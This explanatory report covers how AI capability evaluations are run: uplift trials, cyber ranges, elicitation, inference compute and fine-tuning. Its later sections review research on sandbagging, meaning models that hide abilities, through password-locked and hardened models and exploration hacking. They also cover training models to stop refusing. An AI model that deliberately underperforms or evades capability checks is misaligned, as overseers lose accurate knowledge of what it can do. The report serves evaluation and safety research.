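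### Testing people who have a model's help

In The Last Ones, the model does everything itself. For many threat models, it is more relevant to measure how much further a person gets with a model than without one, which evaluators call uplift. The most direct way to do this is a randomised trial.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to language models and one limited to the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure was how many people completed the core of that process. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a more striking measure afterwards.

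In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the process, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62 (a large increase).

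These results are some evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. About four people in one group and five in the other completed the process, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the chance of completing it. The trial also can't show how much the same models would have helped someone with laboratory training.

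Still, the trial included the physical difficulties that written questions leave out, and it compared the models with what people could already do without them. But it took a summer, and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. By contrast, AISI can run a new model through The Last Ones within days or weeks.

### What a reassuring result assumes

Developers have to make assumptions to claim that a model is safe because it scored low, and Barnett and Thiergart want them to state and defend those assumptions. For an existing model, developers have to assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that their proxy tasks are valid, and that they got the model to show its full ability.

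Barnett and Thiergart call a proxy task valid if a model must be able to do it to cause the harm. An overlooked route to the harm that doesn't require the task would make the proxy invalid. For instance, a model that failed The Last Ones might still write convincing phishing emails for a criminal who could handle the rest of the attack. The range is therefore better suited to showing danger than to ruling it out.

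They think developers could in principle defend these assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only have to find what an attacker would find. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, although they lose much of this advantage if attackers get the weights. The assumptions are harder to defend for a misaligned model acting by itself, because it might find a route no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people miss.

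Predicting that the *next* model will be safe also requires assuming that the precursor capability will appear before the dangerous one, and that there will be enough time between them for somebody to notice and respond. According to Barnett and Thiergart, these assumptions could fail if evaluators test too rarely to catch the precursor in time, or if both capabilities arrive together.

The warning time depends heavily on how fast models are improving. As a rough example, suppose a developer sets the threshold at hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours and the warning level at 10-hour tasks, two doublings below it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would give 16 months of warning. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would give a little over nine months of warning. If the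 developer tests every six months, the warning could arrive up to six months late, leaving about three months to act.

Progress also comes in jumps, so one new model could cross both levels. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can also meaningfully change its estimates. No model had solved the Cooling Tower range until the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

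Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and justifications, have outside experts review them, and halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold. But they argue that nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions, particularly for autonomous systems. Together, these claims seem to require halting development of any high-risk system whose safety case rests on evaluations, however low its scores. Someone who finds that too strict could still support the disclosure requirement, which would let outsiders see which assumptions a reassuring result depends on.

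### When the tasks run out

A set of tasks also stops being informative once models can do nearly all of it. AISI estimates how long each of its shorter cyber tasks would take a human expert, then uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six in every attempt and GPT-5.5 had solved five in every attempt, so the upper ends of their estimated time horizons were very uncertain.

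METR had the same trouble with its own tasks, which mostly involve software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold was solving 12-hour tasks, the test has shown that the model reached it, and the developer should be taking precautions. If the threshold is 40 hours, evaluators can't tell whether a model that solves every task is barely past 12 hours or already past 40. Because the model no longer fails any tasks, they can't use the test as evidence that it is below the threshold.

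AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can keep measuring the trend in their time horizons, even though the limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate time horizons.

The alternative is to build harder tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. But on 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

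GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, never solved Zero Energy. The success rate went from zero to 100% from one tested model to the next. An evaluator who counted only complete solutions would have had no warning, which is a good reason to score partial progress.

The result is somewhat less clear-cut than it looks from the numbers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a setup error that let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported that the institute called the results "a floor, not a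 ceiling", and more computing time or a human helper might have improved them.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence than The Last Ones about breaking through technical protections, but it doesn't show whether a model could get past live defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need active defenders because the simpler settings have become too easy for models. Such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and the results depend on the defenders' skill, so a model might fail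 because it faced an unusually good team.

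## Raising performance with prompts, tools and computing time

A model can fail even a well-chosen test because the evaluator equipped it badly. The prompt may have been confusing, the browser broken or the time limit too short. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training, so an evaluator who neglects them may in effect be testing a much weaker model.

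### METR's working loop

METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) describes a procedure for estimating what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator looks at how the model fails and judges which failures somebody else could easily fix.

The evaluators keep some tasks for practice and reserve others for the final test. They give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason in writing, a command line and a way to handle tasks that involve more text than it can take in at once. The evaluators then run the model on the practice tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures.

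METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and a small fix would work on nearly any task. The scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted an answer without checking it. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix for one task could hurt performance on other tasks. A model that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could be told to hurry, but it might then make careless mistakes on those.

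The same mistake can count as spurious or real depending on its pattern. A line in the prompt may correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but no single instruction will help if the model is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. Similarly, evaluators can tell the model today's date or explain how its scaffold works, because those facts are useful on every task. A hint that helps with only one task would complete part of that task for the model.

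The evaluators fix what they can and run the practice tasks again. They stop once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. Then they run the held-out tasks. If a failure here is spurious, they can still fix it and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the model continue (much as ARC Evals did with GPT-4), or count the attempt as a success. Other failures stand, unless the evaluators decided during practice to patch failures of that type.

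Holding tasks back guards against overfitting, which is adjusting the prompt and scaffold so closely to the practice tasks that the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks. METR treats a practice score well above the test score as a possible sign of this. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the total score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, the evaluators may be gaming the result, since fixing faults shouldn't make a model look less capable. Finally, the evaluators explain every imperfect test run and state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tests that claim by looking for one.

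METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The result also depends on judging which failures are spurious. METR acknowledges in its summary of the method that treating a real failure as spurious overstates a model's abilities, while treating a spurious one as real understates them. It hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month.

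Later guidance keeps the same basic loop but recommends stricter record-keeping. AISI's protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and reports of what worked and what didn't. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, recommended dividing the tasks three ways in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). Evaluators would explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the set and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The network calls reporting results on data used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

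That guidance mostly concerns question-and-answer tests, and it refers people who test agents to METR's example protocol, among other documents. The guidance also tells evaluators not to look at the held-out tasks while tuning, which is stricter than METR's rule. METR's looser rule is defensible for a danger test because repairs at that stage should only raise the score, so any error is on the cautious side. But when evaluators compare two models, the same repairs could favour whichever one they worked on harder.

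### Prompts and tools

Rewriting the prompt is usually the easiest way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators can remove ambiguities, use a format that suits the model or ask it to break the task into parts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that results from a prompt that works badly for a model are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one, so using the same prompt for every model may not be fair. It recommends always scoring models the same way, but using the same prompts only if the purpose of the test requires it.

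Testers also need to check how the model is being run. Companies that host the same model may limit how much text it can process at once or store its weights less precisely, and either can make it perform worse. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores can reveal such problems before the full test.

Missing or broken tools can hide an ability too. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a capable agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a badly designed button. They let people step in when such obstacles are unrelated to the ability under test.

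Deciding when to step in isn't always easy. In one experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where some credentials were stored. METR lists trouble using earlier information as a real failure, but a better note-keeping system might have prevented this one. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities should probably fix the problem and report the fix, because a criminal supervising the same agent would fix it too.

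### Three scaffolds on the same questions

The choice of scaffold can change a score more than many people would expect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model was to try every question three times in each of three scaffolds. In ReAct, the simplest, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that reviews progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, then starts afresh to carry it out.

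On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 20 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault had stopped many of the Claude models' attempts in the two more elaborate scaffolds. When Starace left those attempts out, the gap rose to 28 points for Opus and 22 for Sonnet.

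On the harder questions, Opus, the most capable Claude model in the study, gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the other Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. No scaffold was best for every model. Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct on the harder questions for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The most accurate combination on those questions, Gemini with planner-then-executor, was also the cheapest.

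The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning off to save money, which an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wouldn't do. The best of three noisy scores will beat the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good, so GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is weak evidence of any effect. A 28-point gap is much harder to explain by noise. More effort on elicitation can also produce larger gains. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

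Evaluators therefore have to try several scaffolds on each new model and use the one that works best, as METR recommends. They should choose it by its score on the practice tasks, because the highest score on the test tasks may be partly due to luck.

### Counting the best of many tries

Evaluators can also give a model several tries at a task. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, that is about 40% in 10 tries and 92% in 50. The share of tasks a model solves at least once in k tries is called pass@k. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates of this kind as the main statistics the institute reports when it tests models before release.

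A short test can easily miss a low success rate. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries fifty times will probably see at least one.

The independence assumption can produce large errors when evaluators apply the formula to an average success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time over 100 tasks might have a 5% chance on each task, in which case it would solve about 92 of them if given fifty tries at each. Or it might always solve the same five tasks and never the others, so that it would still solve only five after fifty tries at each. To tell which is true, evaluators have to run each task several times and record its results separately.

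Counting a model's best try is fair only if the actor in the threat model can afford the tries, recognise the successful one and keep going after failures. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer meets all these conditions, since a failed attack wastes only tokens and a successful one is obvious. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions may not be able to tell the one good protocol from nine bad ones. For an intruder in a guarded network, the first failure may set off an alarm and end the attack.

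A model that rarely succeeds on the first try can still do a lot of harm if enough people misuse it. If a thousand criminals each use it to attack a different company once, with a 5% chance of success, about 50 will succeed. The average success rate is the right figure for estimating how many break-ins to expect, while the best-of-fifty figure applies to a single determined attacker. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k or the success rate for a given amount of money alongside a best-case result, because one success may be a poor guide to a typical attempt.

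### AISI's study of inference compute

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. Evaluators usually control it with a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, including its reasoning. In its June 2026 study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI gave models far more tokens than most evaluators do.

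The main experiment tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The researchers added earlier results from 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens, and from The Last Ones, with up to 100 million, for a total of seven benchmarks and twelve models.

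Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if another model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. Each model made five attempts at each task without feedback and five in which it learned whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned.

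The table compares scores at evaluators' usual token budgets with scores at AISI's limits, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the upper end. The last column estimates how much ten times as many tokens would add, by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
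|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

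Gains were small on Terminal-Bench, where AISI's limit was only about 1.4 times the highest usual budget, leaving little room to improve. Models also barely improved on HealthBench, even with over 600 times as many tokens. The averages hide large differences between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the set contained only twelve problems.

The researchers treated a curve as having levelled off if, at the end of the curve, the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens on HealthBench but were still improving at 10 million on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between the usual budget and AISI's limit. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear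 pattern.

All ten models that tried the capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five that tried The Last Ones were still improving at that test's token limit. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the end of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview apparently because it had already completed most of the attack.

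If performance is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A plateau is more informative but not conclusive, because a better scaffold might have made use of the extra tokens.

### Feedback and fresh starts

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The best answer scored higher than the first by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

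Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra attempts added 25 points when the model was told which answers were wrong and 9 when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

A model that keeps guessing until someone tells it that it is right is using information that an attacker may not have. The researchers consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the work, such as by running code. This is often possible in hacking, where an attacker can see whether a login worked, but mostly not for advice on growing a virus.

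Even when the model received no feedback, the researchers scored each attempt by its best answer, without requiring the model to identify it. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The published scores therefore overstate how well the model would perform for someone who used its last answer.

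The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that each used a tenth as many tokens. Ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant reaching a fixed score. The gain was about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 points on Terminal-Bench. On tasks where a model has to build on its earlier work, a short attempt may end before the model makes much progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

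### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

An older model given more tokens often repeats itself or stays stuck, while a newer one is more likely to find its mistake and continue. AISI's researchers separated this improvement into reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves the tasks it can reach) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). On the six of seven benchmarks where they could do this, all except The Last Ones, newer models improved in reach on all six, in reliability on five and in efficiency on only four.

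A small token budget misses much of the progress in newer models, because much of it came from solving harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, rather than from greater efficiency. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each of 289 cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the newest models have much chance of completing. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

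A larger token budget changes the measured trend as well as the scores. AISI estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about two hours on its shorter cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would make the doubling time more than a third shorter. A developer who relied on the smaller budget could overestimate both how far its models are from a danger threshold and how long they will take to reach it.

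The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in that set, as AISI described it in May, took an expert 12 hours. Newer models gained clearly more from extra tokens than older ones on the capture-the-flag puzzles, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but not on the other three benchmarks in that comparison. On roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

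### Matching the effort to the actor

More effort at elicitation gives a better estimate of the most a model can do, but that isn't always what an evaluator needs to know. AISI suggests using elicitation to represent particular attackers, who differ in how well they can build scaffolds, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford.

To test what an amateur with an ordinary account could do, evaluators might leave the model's safeguards on and use prompts that an amateur could write. If the amateur couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, they would measure the average success rate. To test what a skilled criminal group could do, they would need several scaffolds, large computing budgets and many attempts, with whatever feedback the target gives. Such a group wouldn't need much money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists a cost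 of about $80 per attempt at The Last Ones, so fifty attempts would cost around $4,000.

Testing whether a model could act against its own developer requires a different combination of scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. The model may have an excellent scaffold and a very large token budget, because the developer provides both for ordinary work. But no human would pick out its best attempt, and one failure might expose it. Its success rate on the first try, with a large budget, would therefore be more relevant than its best result in fifty tries.

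Developers could misuse this flexibility by choosing an actor weak enough to produce a low score. For a widely available model, METR warns that many users may try different approaches, and only one of them would need to publish a scaffold for amateurs to copy it. The effort level should then reflect the best method likely to spread, even if the actor of concern couldn't have invented it.

Reporting results at several budgets would let readers find the result that matches the budget of the actor they are worried about. Current practice falls far short of this. AISI's researchers looked at 61 published sources on how others had run the seven benchmarks, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 34 didn't say how many attempts the model had at each task.

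If the concern is that someone could steal the model's weights, evaluators have to train the model on the harmful task as well as give it prompts, tools and tokens.

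## Training the model to perform the task

Someone who steals a model could train it further, and so could anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models that the company hosts. Testing a model with prompts and tools shows what it can do without further training, but a developer who worries about these people also needs to know what the model could do after they train it.

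Refusals can make a model score far below what it is capable of. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested it on written questions about biological threats (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It refused to answer and so scored about 0%, while human experts scored roughly 20%. The researchers then trained a copy of the model, and the copy outscored the experts.

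Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They describe four tiers of actor: ordinary users, who rely on bypass tools published by others; skilled developers, who use public fine-tuning tools on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model; and a few actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Developers can't rely on most users being in the bottom tier, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

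### What each kind of training needs

Evaluators can train a model to stop refusing, to imitate correct examples, or to improve by trial and error. These have quite different requirements:

| Training | Data | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop refusing | Unsafe requests, with examples or rewards for complying | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Little, if public tools work on the model |
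| On correct examples | Good answers to the task, sometimes only a few | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Someone, or another model, able to do the task well |
| By reinforcement learning | Many tasks and a reliable way to score attempts | Usually the weights, and enough computing power for repeated attempts | Experienced machine-learning engineers |

Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with requests that the released version would refuse. Wallace and colleagues made theirs by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a general science test. The science score is important because clumsy retraining can damage a model and make it look less capable than it is. Attackers can often succeed with less retraining, since a small number of harmful examples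 can undo safety training, according to Tse and colleagues.

Training on correct examples requires someone who can produce them, which is a problem if the model might be better at the task than the people testing it. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check success, but it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds, either because it can't or because it deliberately avoids succeeding (exploration hacking).

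Training can also teach a model something it couldn't do before. This doesn't matter if the concern is that someone will steal the model, since a thief could train it too. It does matter for a hosted model that nobody outside the company can train, because its users are limited to the abilities it already has. If a model gets much better at programming after four examples, it could probably program all along, since four examples are too few to teach much. If the improvement took a million dollars' worth of training, it is much harder to tell whether the model had the ability at the start.

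### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators who train a real model can't tell whether they have brought out all of its ability, because they don't know how much it has. Researchers get around this by building models with a known level of hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

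A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers:

recovery share = (elicited score − hidden score) / (honest score − hidden score)

Suppose a model scores 70 with the password and 30 without it, and training raises the score without the password to 66. The training has recovered 36 of the 40 missing points, a recovery share of 90%. Dividing 66 by 70 would give 94%, but by that measure a method that did nothing would get 43%. The recovery share can exceed 100% if training teaches the model something new or if the scores are noisy, and it is negative if training makes the model worse. Even 90% might not be enough for a safety test. If the danger threshold were 68, the evaluator would wrongly place this model below it.

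Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, explain mistakes in code, and answer multiple-choice questions. The locked models were small, with around 7 billion parameters. On the tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. The multiple-choice test required a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn very little about what the trainer wants from a one-letter answer.

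Training on one category of mathematics problem also recovered the model's hidden ability in the others, often even when each category had its own password. But training on a kind of problem that the model had never hidden its ability to solve was not very effective. Evaluators who train a model on a harmless subject to avoid handling dangerous material therefore may not bring out an ability that it hides only on dangerous subjects.

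Training on good examples did not always recover all of a model's hidden skill. A large gap remained in explaining code mistakes, probably because the experimenters had used reinforcement learning to create the hidden skill, and it produced better explanations than the reference ones.

When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own best, however many examples they saw. They pointed out that this weakened a conclusion Anthropic had drawn about Claude 3, because Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities by training Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

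They also tried reinforcement learning, without giving the model any good examples. In one version, the model generated 640 answers, the experimenters trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. A model that had learned to output random text produced no good answers to train on.

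Combining reinforcement learning with examples of middling quality often produced high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. This is probably the most useful method for an evaluator who can recognise an expert answer but can't write one, although it depends on the first stage producing some successes.

### Hardened models and activation editing

Hofstätter and colleagues later tested a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but activation steering could not. Activation steering changes the lists of numbers, called activations, that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked, so Hofstätter and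 colleagues recommended that method.

Le and colleagues thought steering had failed because earlier researchers had done it the wrong way. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it hid its ability, and took the average difference between the two as a direction, v. They then edited the activations h at a few layers:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

The subtraction removes whatever the activations contain along v, and the addition puts in t\*, the average amount found in honest answers. Earlier methods added a fixed push regardless of where the activations would end up. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 60% of the way to their honest value and then jumped, so a push that fell short of that point would have seemed to do nothing.

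On multiple-choice questions, the activation edit recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, however, Tice et al. (2025) had used noise to restore the full performance of a large model that underperformed without being told to. The activation edit worked about as well on three models specialised in writing code, but recovered only 39% of a general model's hidden coding ability.

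The edit does not change the weights and can work with as few as two pairs of honest and dishonest answers. But the evaluator needs access to the model's internals and some examples of honest behaviour, and those examples are missing if a model never shows its ability. Harmless questions can supply them, since a direction taken from school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. However, the examples have to show the same kind of concealment as the behaviour being tested. A direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered about 0% of the lost performance when training had caused the underperformance.

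Fine-tuning and the activation edit both failed on a hardened model. Following a design by Hofstätter and colleagues, Le and colleagues gave a password-locked model further training that disrupted its internal processing whenever the password was absent. Fine-tuning then recovered no more than 19% of the ability, and the activation edit recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse. With the password, the model was still within four percentage points of its original accuracy. An evaluator without the password might reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the ability, because it failed even after training.

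The choice of measure can hide such a failure. Le and colleagues tested the activation edit on a hardened model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the ability when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But much of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and the share fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

Fine-tuning can fail on ordinary password-locked models too. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested two password-locked models from Hofstätter and colleagues, along with hardened versions of both. Their method trains only a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. They choose the heads whose activity becomes least connected to that of related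 heads when the model hides an ability. The table gives accuracy in per cent, not recovery shares. For the two training methods, it shows the average over five runs and the spread between runs.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-following | Hardened, base | Hardened, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |
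| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

On the ordinary locked models, showing five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning the whole model. On the hardened base model, fine-tuning did much better than prompting, which is hard to reconcile with its failure in Le and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different models and training procedures, so either result could depend on those details. Niyigaba and colleagues used few training examples, which may explain some of the weak results, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

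One failed attempt at fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators should also try prompting, repeat the training several times and pay attention to the best run, since that is the one an attacker would keep. An average of 28% with a spread of 17 points suggests that some runs recovered much more than others.

### Whether artificial cases predict real ones

All these experiments assume that a deliberately locked model resembles a real model with an undiscovered ability, but the two may differ in several ways. A password-locked model can follow a very simple rule, while a real model might fail to show an ability for reasons that vary with the context. The experimenters also train a locked model to do the task well just before, or while, they train it to hide the skill, which may make the skill unusually easy to recover. Finally, the locked models in Greenblatt and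 colleagues' main experiments at least attempted the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to improve, but a real model might not attempt it.

Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether their locks were too superficial by training very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock present from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked only after training. The number of examples was still small, but the toy task was much simpler than writing code.

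Alignment researchers have since found that many implanted behaviours are surprisingly fragile. For example, training a model to talk like a pirate often removes an unrelated bad behaviour. They also found that password-locking itself makes a hidden ability easier to recover, probably because the examples with the password keep reinforcing the model's ability to do the task well. When fine-tuning recovers 100% of such an ability, this may be more because the lock is weak than because the method is strong. Researchers can test for this by checking whether irrelevant training recovers the ability just as well.

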